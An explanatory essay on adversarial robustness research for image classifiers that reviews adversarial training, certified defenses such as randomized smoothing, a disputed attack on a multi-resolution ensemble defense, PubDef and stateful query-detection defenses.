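Rice, Wong and Kolter, in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), studied what happens when adversarial training runs for too long. Robust accuracy on new images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and then falls significantly as training continues (*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, 2025). Rice and colleagues found that stopping the original method near that peak was enough to match the gains of nearly all the newer variants of adversarial training. On the leaderboard, the original method with early stopping has 53.42%, against 53.08% for TRADES, which is consistent with their finding, although the network with early stopping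 was wider.

Progress from better training formulas alone has been slow since then. Among RobustBench models that use the WideResNet-34-10 architecture and no extra or synthetic images, the best robust accuracy was 53.08% in 2019, 56.17% in 2020 and 58.04% in 2022. The two models from 2024 scored slightly lower. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its own variant with earlier ones on a smaller network. In that comparison, a method from 2020 reached 50.09% robust accuracy, while one from 2023 reached 49.40% with slightly better clean accuracy.

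Training data made a much larger difference. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same network on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and images from a diffusion model. Raising the synthetic share from zero to 90% increased accuracy under a 40-step attack from 56.85% to 73.77%, and clean accuracy from 77.16% to 94.40%. Diffusion models have thus improved robustness more by supplying training images than by filtering inputs.

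In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how the robustness of adversarially trained networks depends on their size and on the amount and quality of the training data. They used the results to train the model that leads RobustBench. Their formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that getting close to this by scaling alone would be impractical. In a small test, people also scored no better than about 90% on the altered images, because some perturbations within 8/255 change a tiny CIFAR-10 picture so much that its original label no longer fits. Part of the remaining gap to 100% may therefore come from the altered images rather than the models.

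Making a model robust still lowers its accuracy on ordinary, unattacked images. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds a substantial drop even between networks with the same architecture. Its best undefended CIFAR-10 model classifies 99.44% of ordinary images correctly, while RobustBench's leader classifies 93.68% correctly and so makes about eleven times as many mistakes.

### Did researchers follow the benchmark or the results?

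The evidence suggests that researchers chose adversarial training for its results rather than because of the requirement. More than twenty of the adversarially trained models on RobustBench come from 2019 and 2020 conference papers, written before the leaderboard could have influenced them. The leaderboard mostly lists defenses that its rules permit, so it can't show what share of all research these papers made up. But adversarial training was clearly popular before any entry rules favored it.

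Other ideas could enter under the same rules, and several failed. A method that keeps the classes apart inside the network has 0.28% robust accuracy on RobustBench, and one that reshapes the network's gradients has 0.26%, although leading conferences had published both. A third, which penalizes sharp bends in the network's error, did much better at 38.50%. So some real robustness was possible without adversarial training, but only adversarial training kept improving.

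The adaptive-attack requirement helped concentrate research on adversarial training by exposing weaknesses in rival defenses. It probably also made adversarial training the safer project, since its variants are much easier to test. This would draw researchers toward adversarial training even if an equally good alternative existed, and the leaderboard strengthens the incentive by ranking variants publicly.

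The benchmark's influence is easier to see in the problem researchers chose to work on. They spent years raising one score on one collection of tiny photographs, against one type of perturbation at one strength. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) point out that most defense research addresses a single type of attack, usually one with a similar fixed limit on its strength. They tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including color changes and small distortions of shape, each at 20 strengths. Average robustness had improved, but against the worst attack for each model, all 16 did worse than random guessing.

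## Did the requirement drive the growth of certified defenses?

Researchers who don't want to work on adversarial training can avoid the open-ended search for adaptive attacks by proving that their defense works. A correct certificate rules out every attack within its bound, so there is no need to test attacks within that bound. If strict reviewing made empirical defenses unattractive, certified defenses were an obvious alternative.

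### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues gave randomized smoothing, the most widely used certified method, its standard form in 2019. The method takes any image classifier, called the base classifier, and builds a new one that decides by vote. The new classifier adds fresh random noise to each of many copies of an image, runs the base classifier on every copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve whose standard deviation $\sigma$ sets its strength. A small perturbation to the image shifts all the noisy copies slightly, so it can change the vote only slightly, and a class with a large lead still wins.

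Suppose the leading class would get at least a share $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies, and the runner-up at most $p_B$. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Length here means the $\ell_2$ norm: square the change to each color value, add up the squares and take the square root. $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its middle, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$, and by symmetry $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)=-1.28$. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$:

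$$R=\frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28+1.28)\approx 0.64$$

If color values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with this budget could change a single value by 163 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 3 steps each.

The formula comes from the worst case, a base classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the image must lie 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, which is 0.64 at this noise level. An attacker who moves the image 0.64 straight toward the boundary puts it on the boundary, where the vote splits evenly. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any other base classifier with the same vote shares, the attacker must move the image at least as far to split the vote. The guarantee therefore holds however the base classifier works, even if it masks its gradients.

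Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so the certification procedure estimates them:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as a guess at the leading class.
2. Draw 100,000 new copies and count how many get that answer.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower limit for $p_A$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the limit is above one half, assign all remaining votes to the runner-up, so that $p_B=1-p_A$, and report the radius. Otherwise, decline to certify the image.

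The result is a proof with a small chance of error. More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognize, even for a base classifier trained on noisy images. The number of copies also limits the radius, so even a unanimous vote over 10,000 copies can't certify more than about 3.2 times $\sigma$.

### Bounds computed from the network itself

Other methods analyze the network directly. Interval bound propagation starts with the range each color value can take under attack, such as 8 steps up or down. It then works out the lowest and highest value each neuron can reach, layer by layer. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no allowed perturbation can change the answer.

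The ranges are usually too wide because the method ignores how neurons depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both copy an input that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the calculation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, such errors make the bounds of an ordinary network useless. Researchers therefore train networks so that the computed bounds stay narrow. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that the loosest bounds, counterintuitively, have worked best in this kind of training, because they change more smoothly as the weights change. Exact verifiers can then certify more images by splitting the problem into cases, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

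A third approach limits how quickly the network's scores can change. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network can't either, and the top score's lead over the runner-up, divided by $\sqrt{2}$, is a certified $\ell_2$ radius. Without such a limit, even a large lead can disappear after a small change to the input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, gives an example using one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network's lead of 10.2 vanished within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with the limit had a certified radius of 0.24 around the same image.

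### Did certification come before the requirement?

The idea behind certified defenses dates to the 2013 paper that introduced the term "adversarial example". In it, Szegedy and colleagues calculated bounds on how much each layer of a network could amplify a perturbation, although the bounds were very large. By 2017, researchers had published several exact verifiers, a formal robustness guarantee for classifiers, and a way of training networks to limit their sensitivity. Carlini co-wrote one of the verification papers that year.

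Two facts about 2018 also suggest that the attacks on the ICLR defenses did not start this research. Athalye and colleagues restricted their study to defenses without a proof, which implies that some defenses already had one. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter presented a method for training provably robust networks at ICML 2018, where the attack paper won its award, so there was hardly time for either paper to have prompted the other.

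Smoothing came slightly later. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, trace it to two papers that proposed it as an empirical defense. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues then derived a guarantee for it from differential privacy, the mathematics of protecting personal data, and Cohen and colleagues replaced this guarantee with the exact radius. So one of the main certified methods began as an empirical defense that could easily have been listed among the broken ones.

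Researchers' stated motives point more clearly to the attack papers. Cohen and colleagues cite the broken defenses of 2017 and 2018 and describe later work on guarantees as "aiming to escape this cat-and-mouse game". *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) still cites the 2018 attacks as a reason to want proofs. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) argues that models that pass current evaluations may fail against later attacks.

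Safety is a second motive, unrelated to publishing or even to attackers. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point to safety-critical uses such as advising unmanned aircraft on maneuvers, and Mohapatra and colleagues mention self-driving cars. Someone who has to show that an aircraft system won't fail needs a guarantee whether or not anyone is trying to make it fail. One of the early exact verifiers appeared at a conference on computer-aided verification, a field that seeks similar guarantees for conventional software and hardware.

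These papers cite the failure of empirical defenses as their motivation, not the difficulty of publishing them. If reviewers had kept accepting poorly tested defenses, outside researchers could still have broken them, and the case for proofs would have been just as strong. Stated motives are weak evidence, though. Researchers rarely say in an introduction that they chose a topic because it was easier to publish, and citing a famous failure is a convenient way to begin. Certified research began before the requirement, so the requirement can't have started it. It may well have sped up the growth after 2018, but the attacks would have caused much of that speedup without any change in reviewing.

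### What certification has achieved

The table shows recent results for $\ell_2$ perturbations. LipNeXt limits how quickly scores can change as the image changes, and its largest version has two billion parameters. Sun and colleagues got the smoothing results by testing a method that Carlini, Tramèr, Kolter and others proposed in 2022. The method uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy of the image before an ordinary classifier labels it.

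| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 86.6% | 0.50 | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 1.00 | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 74.4% | 1.00 | 52.4% |

On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing's certified accuracy has risen from the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 to 52.4%. Diffusion models lost much of their claimed robustness as empirical filters, but when they serve as denoisers for smoothing, the guarantee depends only on the vote, and a better denoiser produces more votes for the correct class. Sun and colleagues' new method chooses the noise level separately for each image. On ImageNet, it scores a few points below the best fixed level at radii up to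 1.5, but it certifies 17.0% of images at radius 2, where that fixed level certifies none.

It would be a mistake to compare LipNeXt's 81.7% with the 73.71% of RobustBench's leading model and conclude that proofs have overtaken empirical defenses. RobustBench lets the attacker change every color value by 8/255. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this adds up to an $\ell_2$ length of

$$\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$$

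which is about twelve times the radius of 0.14. A smoothing certificate has to reach 1.74 to cover every attack that RobustBench allows. At 1.75, the best result that Sun and colleagues report is 8.83%. On ImageNet the problem is worse because the images are larger. A bound of 4/255 corresponds to a length of about 6.1, and the 2019 classifiers certified only 12% of images at a radius of 3.

Interval bounds are better suited to limits on each color value. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, the network trained for certification had a certified accuracy of about 36% at 8/255, less than half the accuracy of RobustBench's leader under attack. Much of this gap comes from the leader's size and its synthetic training images, since an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the certified one beat it by only about five points under attack. The certified network also had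 lower clean accuracy. De Palma describes the same pattern more generally, with certified training lowering both clean accuracy and empirical robustness compared with adversarial training.

For smoothing, there may also be a theoretical obstacle. Mohapatra and colleagues discuss several proofs that certificates based only on vote shares can't combine large per-value bounds with high accuracy on large images. They show that certificates can in principle overcome this obstacle by also using information about how the votes change around the image, but in practice estimating this information takes a lot of computation.

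Researchers can overstate progress even when their defenses come with proofs. Training with interval bounds involves settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, and most papers report one hand-picked combination. Kaulen and colleagues tuned each method with a similar automated search and compared the whole range of trade-offs. Many methods did better than their inventors had reported, and the advances of recent years were much smaller than claimed, especially at larger bounds. Similarly, in adversarial training, early stopping matched the gains of most newer variants.

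### The cost of a certificate

LipNeXt produces a certificate with a single run of the network, while smoothing needs thousands. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 noisy copies, and about 23 seconds with their own method. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image with 100,000 copies on older hardware. Hu and colleagues note that smoothing is so slow that most tests of it have used at most 1,000 images. They also argue that even a 0.1% error rate is too high for security-critical uses.

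A user who only wants a prediction, without a certificate, can get one much faster. Using 100 noisy copies of each image, a 2019 ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and was right 65% of the time. It gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote among the copies was too close, and an attacker can raise that share by altering images to make the vote closer. Certification is also getting faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise passes through the network, and reports a nearly tenfold speedup.

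### Do certificates make a system secure?

In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that today's certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security". They work on certification themselves, and their paper partly lists problems for the field to fix.

Their central objection is that a certificate shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is right or that nobody has tampered with the image. An attacker can move an image well past the boundary into the wrong class, and the altered image may then get a certificate. Brau and colleagues accept this and say in their definition that a confidently wrong model stays confidently wrong throughout the certified region.

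But users can learn more from a certificate than Cullen and colleagues allow. Suppose attackers can move an image by less than 0.5, and the user acts only on answers with a certified radius of at least 0.5. If an attack had changed the answer, the original image would lie within 0.5 of the altered one and have a different answer, which the altered image's certificate rules out. The rule therefore rejects every successful attack within that limit, apart from smoothing's small chance of error. It also rejects some correct answers. The smoothing classifier in the last row of the table has 74.4% clean accuracy and 64.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, so it would lose about 13% of its correct answers. The user still can't tell whether the model would have been right about the original image.

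Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, who can skip the certified region when they search for an attack. They sensibly recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, but a white-box attacker can calculate them anyway. The harm is limited to making attacks outside the certified region easier to find, because no attack inside it can succeed.

The objection about coverage is harder to answer. An attacker who rotates an image, or who spreads small changes over all its pixels, can easily leave a small $\ell_2$ region. Cullen and colleagues add that many certified regions are too small even to rule out changes a person wouldn't notice. Researchers have responded by certifying against other kinds of attack. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) covers attackers who change labels in the training data, and Brau and colleagues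 describe certificates for text that hold for up to a certain number of edits. But each certificate covers only its own kind of attack. Empirical defenses have much the same weakness, so the objection is a reason not to rely on certificates alone, but it isn't a reason to prefer an untested filter.

Practitioners also lack good criteria for choosing a method, according to Cullen and colleagues, because papers rarely compare how much computing time and memory each one needs. Kaulen and colleagues partly address this with their trade-off curves, which help users choose a method based on whether they need high clean accuracy or strong guarantees. However, the curves compare only methods based on interval bounds.

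A certified defense's theorem may be correct while the program that issues the certificates is wrong. Brau and colleagues report that a team checking one certifier with formal verification software found exploitable errors in the original implementation. In one demonstration, that implementation certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance for an even larger share. Some programs also estimate a network's sensitivity with a method that approaches the true value from below. If they stop too early, they underestimate the sensitivity and report radii that are too large. Formal verification can fix such errors, but an ordinary attack can also reveal them. A careful researcher should therefore still attack a certified defense, even though the theorem makes this look unnecessary.

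Finally, Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "certified" will make users careless about other protections. They acknowledge the argument that a partial guarantee is better than none, but reply that a misunderstood guarantee can do harm. They support this mainly by analogy with differential privacy, where companies may advertise a guarantee that protects users very little. They give no case in which a robustness certificate misled anyone. This doesn't show that the danger is small, since certified models are still mostly research projects, but it does make the warning a prediction about future products. A clear statement of the threat model would address most of this concern.

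### Displaced or added?

Much of the best certified work builds on adversarial training. Leading methods based on interval bounds combine two measures of error:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{bound}}$$

$L_{\text{attack}}$ is the error on adversarial examples found by an attack, and $L_{\text{bound}}$ is the largest error that the interval calculation can't rule out. With $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary adversarial training, and with $\alpha=1$ the network trains on bounds alone. Values in between give the best results. De Palma trains a certified network to imitate the internal signals of an adversarially trained one, which significantly improves the trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness.

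The synthetic images that improved adversarial training also help certified networks. In LipNeXt's tests on CIFAR-10, making the network larger without extra data eventually reduced certified accuracy, and adding synthetic images solved the problem.

The same people often did research on both certified and empirical defenses. Kolter worked on provable training in 2018, smoothing in 2019 and overfitting in adversarial training in 2020. Carlini and Tramèr, who broke many empirical defenses, helped develop the smoothing method with the best ImageNet results in the table. Certified papers make up a large share of the defenses in Zhang's citation counts, but certified research could have grown without drawing researchers away from empirical defenses.

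Adversarial training, then, did not lose out to certification. It is less clear whether other empirical defenses did. A student who might have designed a new detector in 2018 could have worked on smoothing instead, and nobody has counted such decisions. But certification's mathematics and its roots in software verification suggest that many of the people who worked on it would not otherwise have designed detectors. Research on certification probably added far more work on defenses than it displaced.

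## Were useful defenses turned away?

A broken defense is less robust than claimed, but it may still be useful. The strongest argument that the evaluation standards were too strict is that critics discarded defenses that helped a little, sometimes broke them with faulty attacks, and judged them all against an attacker that few real systems face.

### What remained after a break

The simplest way to judge whether a broken defense has any value is to compare it with the same model without the defense. In 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr and colleagues, broke thirteen defenses and described most of them as "ineffective at increasing robustness even partially", because the new attacks lowered their accuracy to that of a baseline model.

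When Tramèr and colleagues attacked one of the thirteen, a detector, it rejected honest users' images more often than the attacker's. The detector adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the network's scores change too much. Its reported detection rate for adversarial images on CIFAR-10 was 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues altered images so that their scores resembled those of an ordinary picture from another class, even under noise. The detector caught none of these images, but it still rejected some unaltered ones.

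A few defenses kept a small benefit. Mixup inference ended up 1.4 percentage points above the same model without it. The only speech defense among the thirteen transcribes part of a recording and checks whether the result matches the beginning of the full transcript. The new attack succeeded every time, but the median change it needed rose 12%, from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536 sound levels. Tramèr and colleagues considered this no great improvement on very simple defenses.

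A defense with a small benefit might still be useful if it adds to adversarial training, and several of the thirteen papers claimed theirs did. But many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. Adversarial training needs an attack that reliably finds adversarial examples, and if the defense hampers that attack during training, the network doesn't learn to resist a stronger one.

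DiffPure, the diffusion purifier, is the best example of a broken defense that kept substantial value. It still had about 43% accuracy under attack, where an undefended network would have been near zero, and researchers went on developing purifiers. Measuring that value took a strong attack, because under a weak one, a defense that adds 40 points of robustness can look the same as one that adds none. Anyone who wants to keep partly useful defenses therefore needs adaptive testing too. Such defenses can still be overlooked if readers see the word "broken" and ignore the remaining accuracy.

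### A break that exceeded its bound

Critics can also make mistakes. The best-documented case began in August 2024, when Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a new defense in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). It works in three steps:

1. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each and feeds them to the network together.
2. It takes a prediction from many of the network's layers, where an ordinary classifier uses only the last.
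3. It combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax. The rule rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, and then, in the released code, uses each class's third-highest score.

The defense needed no adversarial training and only one run of the network per image. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain gray image and followed the gradient toward a class, they got a recognizable image of that class. Robust networks often behave this way, which suggested that the gradients were not masked.

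In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that they had broken the defense. They trained it with its released code and attacked it at 8/255, adding one technique at a time.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
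| Same attack on a copy that averages the layers' predictions instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Plus averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Plus further steps against the real defense | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| Plus several restarts | 3.5% | 0.3% |

CIFAR-100 is a similar collection of small photographs with 100 classes. Zhang and colleagues also tested the original evaluation. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failures against the real defense were weak evidence of robustness.

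Fort (2025) tried to reproduce the break, could not, and explains why in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and the image should have stayed within 8/255 of the original throughout. The code instead measured each round's changes from the previous round's result, so the changes could add up. The largest change to a color value was 8 steps of 1/255 after the first round, about 16 after the second and about 24 after the third, and it could reach 160 after the twentieth. One image in the paper differs from the original by 83 steps and is visibly damaged.

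Jie Zhang agreed with this diagnosis in an email on December 10, 2024, and Tramèr apologized publicly two days later. The final figures depended on changes far outside the stated threat model, so they did not demonstrate a valid break under the critics' own rule.

The corrected attack reduced accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. The defense still lost most of the robustness it had shown under AutoAttack, so the verdict on its main claim did not change. Even the first version contained enough evidence for that verdict. The error was in how the code linked the rounds, so the single-round results were probably valid, and those had already reduced accuracy to 27.5% and 19.5%.

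The first version was wrong, however, to say that the defense had almost no robustness. An undefended network's accuracy usually falls to 0% under such an attack, so 14% on a task with 100 classes may be a small but real improvement. Fort argues that a stronger version, which combines predictions from 54 layers, does better, and he measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100 in a preliminary test. That result is consistent with the corrected figure because the two tests used different models. Zhang and colleagues had attacked the released code because the larger models weren't public, while Fort describes that code as a quick demonstration. Carlini and colleagues anticipated this problem in their 2019 guidelines, where they ask authors to release the exact model they evaluated because a different one is much less useful to critics.

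Fort also disputes what should count as a successful attack. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two images, altered within the 8/255 limit, that had fooled his model, and offered a few classes to choose from. Most people chose the same classes as the model, a road for an altered house and a mountain for an altered sea. If an alteration changes what people see, it is unfair to count the model's answer as a mistake.

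This is a reasonable objection to a bound of 8/255 on tiny images, but two images are too few to show how often the problem occurs. In the human test by Bartoldson and colleagues described earlier, people still gave the original label for about 90% of altered images, so changes of this kind probably explain only part of the fall from 62% to 11%.

The dispute also shows that an attack can be easier to check than a defense. Anyone with the altered images can check whether an attack kept to its bound by subtracting the originals and looking for the largest difference, which takes seconds and no expertise. To check a claim of robustness, someone may have to invent a new attack. Critics can therefore make their work easy to verify by publishing the altered images along with the code.

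Fort had a strong motive to check, and he found the error within weeks. An author who had moved on to other work, or who hesitated to challenge well-known critics, might never have looked. Similar errors may have gone unnoticed elsewhere, but they were probably uncommon among the best-known breaks, since the people who built the defenses broken in 2020 had confirmed the results in all but one case. The revised paper on Fort's defense acknowledges the bug and the need to test attacks rigorously too.

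### Games that no attacker plays

Some researchers objected to the test itself. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that most defense papers studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. It appeared in July 2018, the month ICML gave its award to the attack on the ICLR defenses. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped start research on adversarial examples and later co-wrote the 2019 guidelines.

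"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no convincing example of a real product or service whose attackers must make changes that nobody can notice. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture to evade automatic detection, because their viewers don't mind. A spammer who sends advertisements as images can design each one from scratch, so the image doesn't have to stay close to an original. A malware author can rewrite a program in countless ways as long as it still does its job.

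Most of this criticism implies that tests should use a stronger attacker, since a real one can change an image by far more than 8/255 per pixel. That is no reason to accept a defense that fails even within that limit. But two of the arguments favor defenses that the usual test would reject.

In the standard test, the defender commits to a model and the attacker then studies it. If the attacker has to move first, the defender can collect the altered inputs and train a new model to recognize them. Spam filtering is a repeated contest of this kind. Gilmer and colleagues point out that Carlini and Wagner broke the 2017 detectors without discussing whether those detectors might still be useful for reacting to attacks already in circulation. A detector that recognizes an earlier attack could be worth running if its owner can update it quickly.

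The other argument is that a classifier can save money even if a specialist could defeat it in a week. Companies use statistical malware detectors even though they assume that a determined attacker can fool them, because many attackers lack the skill or incentive to try. A detector can also send suspicious files to the right expert sooner.

### PubDef and the secret model

David Wagner, one of the researchers behind the 2017 and 2018 breaks, co-wrote *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023), which argues for assuming a weaker attacker. The paper describes the white-box assumption as unrealistic because it gives attackers powers that are hard to obtain in practice. It also argues that defending against those powers lowers ordinary accuracy too much. In its comparisons, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 to 18 percentage points.

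The PubDef paper proposes that a company first use every protection outside the model, such as keeping the weights secret, limiting the number of queries and watching for suspicious ones. The main threat left is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes an adversarial example on a different model, called a surrogate, and hopes that it also fools the target. This often works, because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. PubDef assumes the attacker can use any public model as the surrogate but can't train a new one or send many queries.

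To train a PubDef model for CIFAR-10, the developer follows these steps:

1. Choose four public models that differ in their training: one ordinary model, one robust to limits on each color value, one robust to limits on $\ell_2$ length, and one robust to natural image corruption.
2. Use projected gradient descent to compute adversarial examples on these models.
3. Train the new model on both the original images and the altered ones, with the correct labels.

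The altered images come from fixed models, so the developer can prepare them once. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that a typical PubDef run takes about half as much computing as adversarial training.

The PubDef paper tested its defense against 11 transfer attacks generated from each of 24 public models, 264 combinations in all, and reported accuracy under the most damaging combination. It compared PubDef with the most robust adversarially trained models of the same architecture on RobustBench.

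| Dataset | Defense | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | PubDef | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | None | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% |
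| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef was trained against only three or four of the 264 combinations. On CIFAR-10, the most damaging of the remaining combinations lowered its accuracy by just 1.7 points more than the ones it was trained on. On ImageNet, the difference was 7.6 points. Attacks computed on several public models at once were no more effective than the best attack computed on a single model.

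PubDef is weak against attacks outside its threat model. A white-box attack reduces its accuracy to 0%, and Square Attack, which only needs to query the model, reduces it to 8.8% on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries per image. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore combined PubDef with an existing defense that adds random noise. This raised its accuracy under Square Attack to 79.8%, compared with 78.9% for an adversarially trained model with the same noise. But the noise also lowered PubDef's accuracy on clean images from 96.1% to 88.9%, which reduced its lead over adversarial training from about 11 points to 4.

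The assumption that attackers can't train a model is less likely to hold than the one about queries. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a well-funded attacker could collect suitable images, train a private surrogate and possibly get past the defense. Their rules also imply that attackers could use a PubDef model for the same task as a surrogate if anyone published one.

*TransferBreaker* (2026), a speech-recognition defense, shows how to test such a claim more thoroughly. It protects models that a company has adapted from a public model using its own private recordings. The evaluation gives the attacker more knowledge in stages. At one stage, the attacker knows the defense procedure and trains a surrogate on public recordings. At the next, the attacker also has the target's private training data and every setting except the random starting point. The extra knowledge raised the attack's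 measured strength by only about 4.5 points in each of four comparisons. The evaluation ends with a full white-box attack, so readers can see how much of the protection depends on each secret.

### Can a narrow claim meet the requirement?

The requirement leaves room for defenses like these, as long as their authors attack them within the stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues write in their guidelines that a spam detector whose attackers can't see the model needs a very different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system. Critics must also stay within the stated threat model, so the white-box attack that reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0% does not count as breaking it.

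Carlini complained in 2020 that narrow claims kept defense papers out of leading conferences, but ICLR accepted PubDef for 2024 despite its narrow claim. This shows that reviewers could accept a defense with no white-box robustness. One acceptance can't show how such papers usually fare, though, and a paper co-written by Wagner may not be typical.

The critics still have a point about the 2019 guidance, which covers only white-box evaluations on the grounds that a defense that survives them will also survive a less informed attacker. RobustBench also ranks models by white-box tests. Researchers who wanted to protect a secret model therefore had to devise and justify much of the evaluation themselves, without the detailed instructions, standard attack and public ranking available for work on adversarial training.

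How often a narrower claim would be enough depends on what outsiders can do to real systems. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported a system in which outsiders could obtain the model and submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires. Another 34.6% reported a system in which outsiders could submit inputs but not obtain the model.

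The survey also found that attack papers often assume an unusual number of queries. Eight of the 11 query-based attacks in an earlier comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and another 16% allowed any number. A defense that forces an attacker to send 5,000 queries would therefore protect systems with lower limits but not those that allow unlimited queries.

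Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often "too generous" to the attacker, although all six types of attack they studied were possible in some of the systems. Practitioners who thought adversarial examples were irrelevant to their work cited access controls or doubted that anyone would attack, according to conference slides by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security*.

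The 4.1% is a share of systems in one survey and doesn't measure how much harm an attack on each would do. It also leaves out models that leak and attackers inside the company. And 48.1% of respondents adapted models from third parties, so an attacker may be able to obtain a model closely related to a secret one. The survey supports research on narrower threat models, but white-box testing can still be useful, because a company whose weights are secret today may want to know what it would lose if they leaked.

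### Detecting repeated queries

Defenses that watch for suspicious queries test whether a realistic threat model is enough to make weakly tested ideas useful. An attacker who can't see the weights often has to estimate the gradient by submitting many slightly different versions of the same image. A stateful defense records past queries and compares each new one with them. If two are too similar, the system rejects the query or bans the account. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) says developers have proposed the same approach against people who try to copy a model by querying it.

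Carlini and Wagner helped develop an early version, published with Steven Chen at a 2020 workshop. So two of the best-known critics of empirical defenses did not object in principle to building one for a weaker attacker. The three also proposed an adaptive attack, query blinding, which disguises each query by transforming the image, for example by rotating or shifting it.

That early defense kept a separate record for each account, so an attacker could get around it by opening many accounts. A later one, Blacklight, keeps a single record for all accounts. It rounds an image's color values and computes a short fingerprint from many parts of the image, so it can search for similar queries quickly. Its developers reported that every attack they tried failed, including query blinding. They estimated that an attacker who waited for the record's daily reset would need about three years to complete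 the fastest successful attack.

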